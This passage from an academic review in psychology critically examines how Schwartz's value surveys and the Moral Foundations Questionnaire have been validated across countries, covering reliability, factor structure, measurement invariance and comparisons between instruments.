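This gives a reason to expect the same values in every society, which Rokeach could only assume. But the derivation is loose, and it would be hard to prove from the three requirements that there are ten values instead of nine or eleven. Schwartz tested one candidate for an eleventh, spirituality, which he defined as the search for meaning in life. He doubted that it followed from the requirements but included items for it anyway. These items formed a separate group in only 42% of the 97 samples he described in 1994, even under a relaxed criterion, and he left spirituality out.

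### The circle

Some goals are hard to pursue together. Seeking personal success can get in the way of helping others, and accepting inherited customs leaves less room for novelty. Other goals are compatible. For example, helping friends and behaving properly both win the approval of people close to us.

Schwartz used such conflicts and compatibilities to arrange the values in a circle. In order, they are self-direction, universalism, benevolence, conformity and tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism and stimulation. Conformity and tradition share one wedge, with tradition on the outside. Two oppositions summarize the circle. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) lies opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness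 and partly to self-enhancement.

The circle implies a pattern in how the values correlate with any other variable, such as age or religiosity. The correlations should fall steadily in both directions around the circle from the value with the highest one. Schwartz's *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* gives an example from a national sample of 5,867 Italians. Age had its highest correlation with tradition, at 0.26, and its lowest with hedonism, at −0.35. In one direction from tradition, the correlations were 0.23 for conformity, 0.24 for security, −0.07 for power and −0.24 for achievement. In the other direction, they were 0.14 for benevolence, 0.13 for universalism, −0.16 for self-direction and −0.29 for stimulation. Schwartz had adjusted the scores for people's general tendency to give high or low answers. This adjustment makes some negative correlations likely,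 but it does not explain why the correlations follow the predicted order almost exactly.

Education fit less well in a South African sample of 3,210 people. It correlated positively with security (0.11) but negatively with the neighbouring values of conformity (−0.18), tradition (−0.13) and power (−0.12). Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, says such departures suggest that several kinds of motivation are at work. That may be true here, but if departures can be explained this way, hardly any single set of correlations could count as evidence against the circle.

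### Multidimensional scaling

The main test of the circle is multidimensional scaling, which turns correlations into a map. A researcher calculates the correlation between every pair of items, and a computer program plots the items as points, placing highly correlated items close together. Suppose ratings of "an exciting life" correlate at 0.5 with "a varied life", 0.1 with "honest" and −0.3 with "respect for tradition". On a good map, "a varied life" will be the closest of these three to "an exciting life", and "respect for tradition" will be the furthest away. The 56 items in Schwartz's first survey have 1,540 correlations, which no flat map can reproduce exactly, so the program searches for the arrangement that fits them best.

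The program maps the items without any information about which value each belongs to. Researchers then inspect the map and try to draw boundaries around the items for each value. Schwartz accepted a region as evidence for a value if he had assigned at least 70% of its items to that value beforehand. He then counted how many times neighbouring regions would have to swap places to produce the predicted order.

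All ten values had separate regions in 29% of the maps from the 97 samples. In another 39%, eight values were separate and the other two were mixed together. The median map needed 1.7 moves to match the predicted order, and all but one of the maps were significantly closer to that order than a random arrangement. The fit was somewhat better in Western countries than in East Asia and South America. Openness was opposite conservation in 96 samples, and self-enhancement was opposite self-transcendence in 94.

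This is strong evidence for the two oppositions and weaker evidence for ten separate values. Researchers draw the boundaries after seeing the map, and Saris and colleagues concede that deciding whether a region contains one value or several is subjective. In four samples, Schwartz also had to use a different view of a three-dimensional map to find the regions. He did not make all the predictions in advance either, since he moved tradition to the outside of conformity after early data contradicted the original arrangement.

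### From value words to portraits

In the Schwartz Value Survey of 1992, people rate abstract words such as "wealth" and "equality", each with a short explanation. This assumes people have already thought about their values in the abstract and can report them. The survey worked less well for adolescents and people with little schooling.

Schwartz and his co-workers therefore wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), whose best-known early version has 40 items. Each item describes someone's goals in two sentences, and respondents say how much that person is like them. The researchers simplified the language until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. The direction of the comparison matters because respondents asked how much they resemble the person might think of many things about themselves that the portrait does not mention.

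When Israeli students answered both questionnaires, the correlation between their two scores for the same value ranged from 0.44 for conformity to 0.70 for stimulation. Each value correlated more strongly with its counterpart on the other questionnaire than with any other value there. The students' average order of priorities was also nearly the same in both formats. So the portraits measured much the same values as the words, but a correlation of 0.44 is too low to treat a person's two conformity scores as interchangeable.

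An even shorter version followed for the European Social Survey, which has interviewed people across Europe every two years since 2002. The survey had room for only 21 items on values, so Schwartz proposed three for universalism and two for each of the other values. He chose items that covered different aspects of a value, and warned that this would lower their internal consistency. GESIS, a German social science institute, notes in its documentation of the 2012 survey that the items and answer format had stayed the same throughout.

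The table gives the figures Schwartz published in 2021 for these three questionnaires and for the PVQ-RR, a later one with 57 portraits that can also measure nineteen narrower values.

| Questionnaire | Items | Average alpha for the ten values | Samples whose maps separated all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 57 (56 at first) | 0.61 | 30% of 49 |
| PVQ-40 | 40 | 0.64 | 44% of 97 |
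| PVQ-21 (European Social Survey) | 21 | 0.57 | 79% of 71 |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | 0.77 | 80% of 90 |

The shortest questionnaire has the lowest alpha but separated the values far more often than the first two. Sample size probably explains much of this. Every European Social Survey sample had more than 1,000 people and came from a relatively developed country, while most of the other samples had between 150 and 300 people. The last column therefore doesn't rank the questionnaires fairly.

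### Scoring a portrait

Stimulation has two portraits in the European Social Survey. One is of a person who "looks for adventures and likes to take risks" and wants an exciting life. The other is of someone who likes surprises and wants to do many different things. Answers run from 1 (very much like me) to 6 (not like me at all), and researchers reverse them so that a higher number means a more important value. Here are two invented respondents:

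| | Mia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Adventure portrait | Like me (2), reversed to 5 | Somewhat like me (3), reversed to 4 |
| Surprises portrait | Somewhat like me (3), reversed to 4 | A little like me (4), reversed to 3 |
| Raw stimulation score | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Average of all 21 reversed answers | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Centred stimulation score | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Mia has the higher raw score, but she says that nearly everyone in the questionnaire is like her, so stimulation matters less to her than her other values do. Tom's raw score is lower, but stimulation matters more to him than his other values do. GESIS recommends subtracting each person's own average, which is called centring, when comparing people or groups and when correlating values with other variables. Raw scores are appropriate for factor analysis and for regressions that include several values.

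Centring makes the scores ipsative, so it reintroduces at the scoring stage the trade-off between values that Schwartz had avoided by using ratings. He argued for centring because behaviour depends on the relative importance of competing values. For example, someone who likes adventure but likes safety more may well stay at home.

### Seven values instead of ten

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing values back in*, used confirmatory factor analysis to test the 21 items in 20 countries and could distinguish only seven values. Hedonism, stimulation, self-direction and security were distinct, but they had to merge the other six into three pairs: power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence.

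The reason is that factor analysis corrects for random error in the answers when it estimates the correlation between two values. Suppose the two power items correlate with each other at 0.30, as do the two achievement items. If each power item correlates with each achievement item at 0.15, the estimated correlation between the two values is 0.15 / 0.30, or 0.5, so the values are clearly distinct. If each power item instead correlates with each achievement item at 0.30, the estimate is 1, and nothing in the answers distinguishes power from achievement. At 0.33 the estimate is 1.1, which means the model is wrong, because a real correlation cannot exceed 1.

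Real estimates came close to these. In the German data for 2012, GESIS reports correlations of 0.98 between power and achievement, 0.92 between conformity and tradition, and 0.83 between universalism and benevolence. These correlations are consistent with the maps, which separated all ten values in most samples. To separate two values on a map, a researcher only has to draw a line between their items, however close together the items are.

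The 2008 study also found that the loadings were equal across countries but the intercepts were not, so researchers could compare the average importance of a value only within certain subsets of countries.

Having so few items made this problem worse. Even partial invariance requires two sound items per value, so a value with only two items fails if either is unsound. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier comparison of Poland and Germany in which the PVQ-40 did better than the 21 items, meeting the requirement for every value except stimulation.

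Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz' Human Values Scale?*, objected to merging the values. They blamed Schwartz's choice of items, which covered many aspects of each value but were less similar to each other as a result. For power, one portrait describes a person who wants to be rich, and the other describes a person who wants respect and obedience. Wanting to be rich could just as well express achievement. Saris and colleagues later found the same problem in the 40-item version and proposed dividing its items into fifteen narrower values.

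### Ten values or nineteen

Schwartz co-wrote both the paper that merged ten values into seven and the paper that proposed fifteen. He could consistently support both because he regards values as a circular continuum. On this view, where to draw the boundary between conformity and tradition is a matter of convenience, and lists of seven, ten and nineteen values divide the same continuum differently.

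Schwartz had offered this answer before the European results. In 1992 he wrote that "our theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary" and that a better one might replace it. But in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) admit that all the studies using the theory had treated the ten values as separate. The continuum also makes the theory harder to refute. If researchers can't tell two neighbouring values apart, that counts against the questionnaire or the way the circle was divided, but not against the circle itself.

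The case for a finer division therefore depends on whether it is useful. Schwartz and colleagues give two examples. People who value self-direction tend to score high on the personality trait of openness, but only the part of self-direction concerned with independent thought accounts for this. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about the security of society were more likely to think that immigration has bad consequences, but concern for personal security did not predict this view, a difference that a single security score would have hidden.

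Schwartz and his colleagues decided where to divide the circle by looking for values whose definitions had several parts, then checking whether those parts separated on 344 earlier maps from 83 countries and in factor analyses.

| Original value | In the refined theory |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thought; action |
| Stimulation, hedonism, achievement | One value each, as before |
| Power | Dominance over people; control of resources |
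| Security | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Following rules; not upsetting others |
| Tradition | Customs only |
| Benevolence | Being dependable; caring |
| Universalism | Concern for others; nature; tolerance |
| New values between the old ones | Face (protecting one's public image); humility |

The refined theory moved humility out of tradition, which changed what a tradition score means. In the European Social Survey, one of the two tradition portraits describes a humble and modest person, and the other describes someone who follows customs. A person who is modest but indifferent to custom gets a middling tradition score on that survey and a low one under the refined theory.

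The new questionnaire had 57 portraits, three for each value. Each portrait was now a single sentence, because the older portraits had two and respondents might agree with only one. Every item also described what is important to the person, while some older items had mentioned wishes or feelings. A study of 6,059 people in ten countries supported all nineteen values, but nine items did not fit their intended values well. Schwartz revised the questionnaire twice more, and the final version is the PVQ-RR.

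Researchers could still use some of their old data. *Applying the refined values theory to past data* (2013) identified several of the narrower values in PVQ-40 answers from 7,352 people in 13 countries. Country averages also became somewhat easier to compare. When Cieciuch and colleagues left out the nine weak items, 10 of the 19 values had equal loadings and intercepts across eight countries, and all 19 passed a newer, more lenient test that allows small differences. The participants were volunteers, mostly women, with 201 to 547 people per country.

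### The PVQ-RR in 49 groups and in China

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, collected answers to the PVQ-RR from 53,472 people in 32 language versions. The scales for fifteen of the nineteen values were reliable in the vast majority of groups, and those for two more were reliable in most groups. The threshold for reliability was an alpha of 0.60, which is lower than the usual 0.70 but reasonable for three-item scales. Local researchers had recruited the samples for their own studies using various methods, so the samples did not represent national populations. The results are therefore poor evidence of what people in each country value, but the variety of samples makes them good evidence that the questionnaire works in varied conditions.

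Almost all the values had equal loadings across groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch did not expect equal intercepts with so many groups, and warned that comparisons of average scores could be biased. They also ran a separate factor analysis for each quarter of the circle, which avoids complications from opposing values but can't show whether neighbouring values in different quarters, such as hedonism and achievement, are distinct.

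In the map averaged across all groups, the nineteen values were in exactly the predicted order. An average map can look tidier than the individual groups' maps because local differences and random errors partly cancel out.

*The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports messier results from a larger study of a single country, in which 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 took the PVQ-RR. The circle broadly matched the theory, though some values were out of place. Alphas ranged from 0.47 for humility to 0.81 for protecting nature, and those for face and dependability were also below 0.60. With three items, an alpha of 0.47 implies that the humility items correlate at only about 0.23 on average.

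Wang and colleagues attribute the misplaced values to Chinese culture. They may be right, but their sample may also have affected the result. They describe it as random, but most participants who gave their age were 20 or younger, and the adults answered online and received a personal report in return. Earlier Chinese results also depended on the sample. Five of six samples fitted the original circle poorly, but the answers of 10,652 university students to the 21-item version fitted it well.

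### Several versions in use

None of the later questionnaires replaced the earlier ones. Schwartz counted about 13 instruments for measuring the ten or nineteen values, including some by other researchers. His 2021 repository offers all four of his own, each in at least 35 language versions. Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026) reviewed 233 publications on measuring personality, including values, in different cultures in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*. They judged the PVQ-21, in use since 2002, acceptable and reported that it had partial scalar invariance, but warned against comparing average scores across cultures.

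Even researchers who use the same version may calculate scores differently. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, a 2025 study that used the Polish PVQ-RR, counted face towards self-enhancement and humility towards conservation. The Chinese study of the same year counted face towards conservation and humility towards self-transcendence. Both choices are defensible because face and humility lie on the boundaries between quarters of the circle. However, the two studies' conservation scores combine different items under the same name.

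### What survived the revisions

The two oppositions have held up best. They appeared in nearly all of Schwartz's early samples, and the overall pattern persisted when he replaced value words with portraits of people and expanded the ten values to nineteen. The pattern therefore probably doesn't depend on the wording or format of one questionnaire.

The exact order of the values is less certain. On the first survey, conformity and tradition usually shared a wedge of the circle, but GESIS notes that on the portrait questionnaires, tradition more often appears next to benevolence and conformity next to security. These shifts are small and between neighbouring values, and in the refined theory, conformity and tradition now occupy successive parts of the circle.

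The claim that the circle covers all the main human values is also fairly well supported. In 19 samples, local researchers added values to the first survey, and almost all of the added values fell into the region of an existing value. The only exception was four values about good citizenship, which formed a separate region among Polish teachers but not among Polish students.

The idea that people have exactly ten basic values has not held up, though Schwartz never quite claimed that they do. The least tested part of the theory is its starting point, the three universal requirements. Maps and factor analyses can show that people in many countries organize their values in similar ways, but not that these requirements are the reason.

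## The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Schwartz's surveys cover the goals that guide people's own lives, including many that have nothing to do with morality. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) is meant to cover only the standards people use to judge conduct right or wrong.

### Five foundations

In 2004 the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed that people in every culture build their moralities on the same few intuitions, which the two psychologists called foundations. Earlier psychologists had often reduced morality to justice or to the prevention of harm, but anthropologists had described moral rules that fit neither. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from research in India by Richard Shweder's group. Brahmins there thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death,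 because doing so violated rules of purity.

| Foundation | Concern |
|---|---|
| Care | Protecting others from suffering |
| Fairness | Treating people justly and not cheating |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group |
| Authority | Respecting legitimate leaders and traditions |
| Purity | Avoiding physical and spiritual contamination |

Haidt and his colleagues call care and fairness the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals, and they call the other three the binding foundations because they hold groups together. In the United States, liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on the individualizing foundations, and conservatives score higher on the binding ones.

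In 2013 the theory's founders set out five criteria for a foundation:

- People commonly use it to judge conduct that does not affect them.
- Breaches of it provoke an automatic emotional reaction.
- It is widespread across cultures, though not necessarily universal.
- There is evidence that people are born prepared to learn it, such as early signs of it in children.
- Evolutionary theory already offers a good explanation of it.

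These criteria exclude purely local conventions, but they don't specify how widespread a concern must be or how early it must appear. They also came nine years after the first list, so they could not have determined which five foundations it included.

### Relevance and judgments

The psychologist Jesse Graham and colleagues published their validation of the 30-item questionnaire in 2011. The questionnaire has six items for each foundation, three in each of its two parts. In the relevance part, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as "whether or not some people were treated differently from others", which counts towards fairness. In the judgments part, they rate how far they agree with statements such as "respect for authority is something all children need to learn". Answers in both parts run from 0 to 5, and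 a foundation's score is the average of its six answers.

The relevance format fits awkwardly with the theory. Haidt argued that people make moral judgments by intuition and find reasons for them afterwards. If so, people may not know which considerations influenced them, and their relevance ratings may reflect what they think ought to matter.

Mixing the formats also caused a statistical problem. Suppose someone rates almost every consideration as highly relevant but agrees with few of the statements. Their relevance ratings for care will look more like their relevance ratings for purity than like their agreement ratings for care. A model with only the five foundations as factors cannot account for that.

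Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, confirmed that existing models of the questionnaire fitted poorly and developed one that separates the effect of an item's topic from that of its format. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analysed answers from 464,229 people in five samples and found that the fit improved greatly when their model allowed for the two formats. Part of the poor fit therefore came from how Graham's group asked the questions, and that part is not evidence against the theory.

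### Weak scales

Graham's group had found that five factors fitted the answers better than one or two. Researchers in several other countries found the same, but the five-factor model still fell short of the usual standards for fit. *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire* (Harper and Rhodes, 2021) cites studies with a comparative fit index below 0.90, a common minimum.

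Internal consistency was often low too. Harper and Rhodes collected published alphas of 0.50 to 0.62 for care, 0.39 to 0.69 for fairness and 0.24 to 0.58 for loyalty. Some of these figures date from 2009, before Graham's group published the validation of the 30-item form, so the lowest may not describe that form well. In Harper and Rhodes's own sample of 428 British voters, alphas ranged from 0.63 for fairness to 0.81 for purity. For a six-item scale, an alpha of 0.63 corresponds to an average correlation between items of only about 0.22.

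Harper and Rhodes also added nine items about liberty and looked for clusters without assuming the five foundations. They settled on three, which they named traditionalism, compassion and liberty, and broadly confirmed them in another 322 people. All the items in the liberty cluster were new, so the original items formed only two clusters, which resemble the binding and individualizing groups. This is suggestive, but the choice of three clusters was partly a judgment. A preliminary test had pointed to five, but they dropped two because those contained so few items.

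The scales often did worse in less Western samples. Akhtar, Francis and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Moral Foundations Questionnaire within a Muslim society*, gave the questionnaire to 370 young adults from Punjab, Pakistan, and found that the five scales were not internally consistent.

### Conflicting results on invariance

Two international studies of the 20-item short form seem to contradict each other. Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier (2020) tested it on students in 27 countries and could not get the five-factor model to work across them. But Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory*, found the same five factors in data from 30 societies.

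Much of the difference comes from how the researchers grouped people. Iurino and Saucier fitted the model to one country at a time, with between 139 and 411 people in each. In all of the first nine countries, the estimated correlation between at least two foundations was above 1, which usually means the model has more factors than the answers can support. They then let some items count towards several foundations. The revised model ran in six of the next nine countries but only two of the last nine.

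Doğruyol and colleagues compared two large groups, WEIRD societies and all others. Large samples give steadier estimates, and combining countries can cancel out their individual peculiarities, so the five factors can appear in the combined data even if they are hard to find in Kenya or Japan alone. Atari and colleagues object to the division itself, because societies differ by degree in how WEIRD they are.

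The two studies also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Doğruyol and colleagues found that the items clustered the same way in both groups but had different loadings, which by the usual standard rules out comparing averages. So neither study justifies concluding from a higher short-form score that one country cares more about loyalty than another.

The full questionnaire also failed when *Foundations of morality in Iran* (Atari, Graham and Dehghani, 2020) compared Iranians with Americans. The items did not even group in the same way in both countries. Some were hard to translate, including one about calling acts wrong because they are "unnatural". The foundations were more closely connected in Iran, whereas American answers split into two nearly separate sets, one for care and fairness and the other for loyalty, authority and purity.

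### Two kinds of fairness

Critics also objected to the theory's account of fairness. Suppose two friends earn $400 for painting a house, one working six hours and the other two. Equal shares would be $200 each, while payment by the hour would give them $300 and $100. People could call either division fair.

The original fairness scale did not separate people who favour equal shares from people who think rewards should follow effort. One item says it is morally wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. People who favour equal shares will probably agree. Someone who thinks rewards should follow effort could agree because the children did nothing to earn the money, or disagree because their parents earned it. A person who cares a great deal about rewarding effort could therefore get a low fairness score.

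Ronnie Janoff-Bulman and Nate Carnes criticized the theory in 2013 for leaving out concern for equality and ignoring systemic inequality. Later critics asked for a separate foundation of proportionality, the idea that people should get rewards and punishments in proportion to what they contribute or deserve. Equality and proportionality are not opposite ends of one scale, since someone can want hard work to be rewarded and also want a smaller gap between rich and poor.

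### Making the second version

Atari and colleagues, who included Haidt and Graham, accepted the criticism and replaced fairness with equality and proportionality. They also wrote new items instead of revising the old ones. They dropped the relevance format because it lowered internal consistency and because some researchers had been using only that half of the questionnaire.

| Stage | People | Countries | Items |
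|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 840 | United States, India | 116 cut to 90 |
| Second survey | 971 | United States, India, Iran | 90 cut to 71 |
| Third survey | 1,549 | United States, Ecuador, China | 71 cut to 50 |
| Fourth survey | 3,902 | 19 others, from Argentina to Japan | 50 cut to 36 |
| Comparison with the first version | 1,410 | United States, India, Canada | 36 |

The researchers removed items that nearly everyone accepted or rejected, that did not fit their intended foundation, or that repeated other items. They chose Iran for the second survey because the first version had worked so badly there, but they stopped at 100 Iranians because economic sanctions prevented them from paying participants. Across all the stages, they had data from 25 populations. Everyone answered online, so the samples left out small traditional communities and people without enough schooling to complete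 an online survey.

Respondents now rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). The six care items include "I am empathetic toward those people who have suffered in their lives", which describes a personality trait more than it expresses a moral judgment. Many other items are still about what people should do or what society should be like, so the questionnaire now mixes moral judgments with self-description.

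### Consistency and comparisons between countries

The people in the last survey answered both versions, which allows a direct comparison. The final column gives the share of item intercepts that differed between the 19 countries of the fourth survey, with each item counted once per country.

| Scale | Alpha, first version | Alpha, second version | Correlation between versions | Differing intercepts |
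|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 5.3% |
| Equality | 0.67 (fairness) | 0.87 | 0.33 (with fairness) | 21.9% |
| Proportionality | 0.67 (fairness) | 0.78 | 0.20 (with fairness) | 11.4% |
| Loyalty | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 24.6% |
| Authority | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 16.7% |
| Purity | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 39.5% |

Consistency improved a lot for care and the two scales that replaced fairness. It hardly improved for loyalty and purity, which were already consistent in this mostly American sample. The first version would probably have done worse in the 19 countries, but the second was reliable in all of them. Its lowest reliability was 0.73, for purity in Japan, on a measure similar to alpha that allows items to have different loadings.

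Some of the gain comes from repetition. Three of the six equality items are slightly different wordings of the claim that the world would be better if everyone had the same income or about the same amount of money. None of the six is about equal treatment, although Atari and colleagues include that in their definition of equality. A person who wants everyone to be equal before the law but opposes equal incomes will get a low equality score.

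This narrowness also limits the evidence for splitting fairness into equality and proportionality. The two scores correlated at only 0.21 on average across the 19 countries, from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. That is good evidence that support for equal incomes is distinct from support for rewarding merit. It is weaker evidence that support for equal treatment is distinct from support for rewarding merit, because the questionnaire barely measures equal treatment.

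The six-factor model fitted the data from the 19 countries fairly well, though its comparative fit index was 0.896, just short of the 0.90 that critics had expected of the first version. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same answers to choose the final 36 items. Four of those items were more closely related to another foundation than to their own. For example, the statement that a sports team's strength comes from its members' loyalty to each other was more closely related to authority than to loyalty.

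To compare countries' averages, the researchers used alignment, a method that looks for the solution with the fewest large differences in loadings and intercepts instead of requiring them all to be equal. The usual rule allows up to 25% of them to differ. Loyalty barely passed, since 28 of its 114 intercepts (six items in each of 19 countries) differed and one more would have exceeded the limit. Purity failed, and Atari and colleagues advise caution in comparing purity scores between countries.

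Purity is also where countries differ most. The average purity score was 4.19 in Egypt and 2.51 in Ireland, and purity scores rose more steeply than any others with a country's cultural distance from the United States. A gap of 1.68 on a five-point scale is probably too large to be due to wording alone, but a smaller gap, such as the 0.42 points between Peru and New Zealand, could come largely from the items.

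The fourth survey also cast doubt on the division into individualizing and binding foundations. In 16 of the 19 countries, all six foundations formed a single connected group. Care and equality separated from the rest only in Ireland and New Zealand, and in Peru the foundations divided differently. The two-part division seems to describe only Americans and a few similar populations.

### What the new scores predict

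Atari and colleagues compared how well the two versions predicted 30 other scores, including religiosity, empathy, political orientation and support for redistribution. On average, the first version explained 30% of the variance in these scores and the second explained 37%. The second version still did better when the researchers left out its extra scale, proportionality, so that scale was not the reason for the improvement.

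The gain is real, but it was shown only for questionnaire answers from the same people, not for observed behaviour. Some of the outcome measures also resemble the new items. For example, Equality correlated at 0.56 with a scale of support for redistribution, which has items about raising taxes to help the poor.

The researchers had predicted 18 correlations, three for each foundation, and 17 turned out as expected. But several outcomes correlated more strongly with a foundation other than the predicted one. Belief in a just world correlated at 0.29 with proportionality, as predicted, but at 0.53 with both authority and purity. Right-wing authoritarianism correlated at 0.69 with authority and 0.73 with purity. The scales for loyalty, authority and purity may be hard to tell apart in practice.

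Agreeing with any of the 36 items raises a score, so people who tend to agree with statements will score high on everything. This may help explain why purity correlated at 0.43 with a measure of psychopathic traits, and equality at 0.32. The theory gives no reason to expect either correlation.

Findings can also change with the version of the questionnaire. In earlier research, women scored higher than men on care. With the new items, the difference was not statistically significant, and Atari and colleagues suggest that some old items had measured nurturing tendencies. The old and new care scores correlate at only 0.57, or about 0.72 after correcting for imperfect reliability, so they measure related but different things. The old fairness score has no equivalent in the new version.

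The first version of the purity scale included an item on whether God would approve of an act, so religious people scored higher almost by definition. The new version doesn't mention God, yet purity still correlated at 0.72 with religiosity. That item alone therefore didn't explain the connection, though two of the new items praise chastity and virginity before marriage, which many religions teach.

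Another objection to both versions is that a conservative's higher loyalty score may reflect which groups the items mention rather than a greater concern for loyalty itself. Harper and Rhodes describe an experiment by Jan Voelkel and Mark Brandt in which liberals endorsed loyalty strongly when the questions were about a labour union instead of the country. Three of the six new loyalty items are about loyalty to one's country or defending it.

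### Tests by other researchers

Researchers outside the original team have since found the six factors in two countries. Stoneman and Wright (2024), in *Moral foundations and political ideology in the UK*, confirmed them in a random sample designed to represent the British population. Such a sample provides stronger evidence than the volunteer samples used in much of the research on the first version. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 in the Turkish context* (2024) supported the same structure among 1,099 people in Turkey, a predominantly Muslim country that was not among the original 25 populations.

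Both results make it less likely that the six factors were an accident of how Atari and colleagues selected the items. But each study covered one country, so neither can show whether British and Turkish averages are comparable.

### Further foundations and morality as cooperation

Atari and colleagues list liberty, honour, honesty, ownership and efficiency as possible further foundations. Liberty has the best-developed items, and they formed a separate cluster in Harper and Rhodes's study. But liberty may have the same problem as fairness did, because earlier research found that American conservatives put more weight on economic liberty, such as property rights, and liberals on the freedom to live as they choose.

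The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry proposed a different way to draw up the list. In his theory, morality as cooperation, moral rules solve recurring problems of living together, and each type of cooperation produces its own kind of rule.

| Moral domain in Curry's theory | Problem of cooperation | Closest moral foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Helping relatives | Care, in part |
| Group | Working together for a shared benefit | Loyalty |
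| Reciprocity | Trading favours without being cheated | Proportionality, in part |
| Bravery | Settling a contest by showing strength | None |
| Respect | Settling a contest by giving way | Authority |
| Fairness | Dividing something that several people want | Equality |
| Property | Recognizing who already has something | None; ownership is a candidate |

Curry and colleagues published a questionnaire for the seven domains in 2019. Like the first MFQ, it has relevance and judgment items. In a separate study, Curry's group searched ethnographic records from 60 societies and found that people almost always regarded the seven kinds of cooperation as good. This is strong evidence that people widely admire cooperation, but it does not show that all of morality is about cooperation.

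The theory's advantage is that it explains why it includes some domains and leaves others out. Its most obvious difficulty is purity, which Atari and colleagues criticize Curry for omitting. The Brahmin son who cuts his hair too soon has not obviously failed to cooperate with anyone. A defender of Curry could answer that following such rules shows commitment to a family or group, but would then have to explain why people also condemn harmless acts done in private.

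When others propose new foundations, Haidt and his colleagues reply that they never meant their list to be closed. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* describes pluralism, the view that morality cannot be reduced to one value, as an empirical claim consistent with the philosophy of Isaiah Berlin. In 2013 the theory's founders wrote that there might be 74 foundations, or 122, or 27, or only five, but "certainly more than one". Two years earlier they had said that one of their five might turn out to be two, just as Eurasia can be counted as two continents.

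The record supports them on this point, and splitting fairness was a reasonable response to evidence. But because the list is open, the theory's defenders can count any new moral concern as another foundation rather than as evidence against the theory. Evidence that the existing foundations are not distinct from one another is a more serious challenge, and the first version of the questionnaire often produced such evidence outside the countries where psychologists had developed it.

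## How far the instruments agree with one another

The theories behind the six instruments divide values very differently. Inglehart's first index has two types, Spranger described six, and Rokeach listed 36 single values. But instruments that differ in the names and number of their values can still rank people or countries in much the same order. To find out whether they do, researchers have to give several instruments to the same people or compare scores for the same countries. Hanel and colleagues found only a few studies that compared theories directly, and these rarely covered more than two.

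### What a correlation between two scales can show

Psychologists have a name, the jangle fallacy, for assuming that two scales measure different things because they have different names. A high correlation between the scales is the obvious evidence against that assumption, but it leaves more room for disagreement than one might expect. Suppose scales A and B correlate at 0.70, and A correlates at 0.50 with churchgoing. The correlation between B and churchgoing must then lie within

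(0.70 × 0.50) ± √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.50²))

which runs from −0.27 to 0.97. It will usually be nearer the middle, at about 0.35, but a researcher can't assume that a finding about A also holds for B.

Low correlations can mislead too, because random error in either scale lowers the correlation. Two scales that measure exactly the same thing should correlate at about the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is only 0.60 if both have a reliability of 0.60. A habit of rating everything highly raises correlations instead.

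It therefore helps to check whether B still improves a prediction that already uses A. If it doesn't, B probably adds little.

### Seven questionnaires and 271 students

Hanel and colleagues asked their Cardiff students to complete seven instruments online, and tested how well each predicted helping others, mental health and environmentally friendly habits. Earlier sections described five of the seven. The other two were Valdiney Gouveia's Basic Value Survey and a task in which people choose how to split points with a stranger.

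The most ambitious comparison available began with seven instruments, but four had to be dropped, mainly for low reliability. No scale in the Study of Values had an alpha above 0.26. That is hard to reconcile with the social scale's split-half reliability of 0.90 in 1951, so the instrument may not be entirely at fault. As a result, the comparison can't show how Spranger's, Rokeach's, Hofstede's or Inglehart's scores relate to Schwartz's. It became mainly a comparison of Schwartz's nineteen values with Gouveia's six groups of three.

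Schwartz argued in 2014 that Gouveia's theory was not distinct from his own. The table shows which of Schwartz's values correlated most highly with each of Gouveia's groups.

| Gouveia's group | Values in the group | Closest Schwartz value | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative | Obedience, religiosity, tradition | Tradition | 0.71 |
| Promotion | Power, prestige, success | Power over people | 0.59 |
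| Excitement | Emotion, pleasure, sexuality | Hedonism | 0.56 |
| Existence | Health, stability, survival | Personal security | 0.47 |
| Interactive | Affection, belonging, support | Achievement | 0.44 |
| Suprapersonal | Beauty, knowledge, maturity | Achievement | 0.37 |

The first match is close to perfect, since two identical scales would correlate at only about 0.77 even with the highest reliabilities reported for any scale on the two questionnaires, 0.69 and 0.87. The last two matches make little sense, since affection and belonging have no obvious connection to personal success. Rating habits are a likely reason, as only 6 of the 114 correlations between the two sets of values were negative, although both sets include values that should conflict. When Hanel and colleagues mapped both sets together and allowed a third dimension, that dimension seemed to separate the two questionnaires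 rather than different kinds of values.

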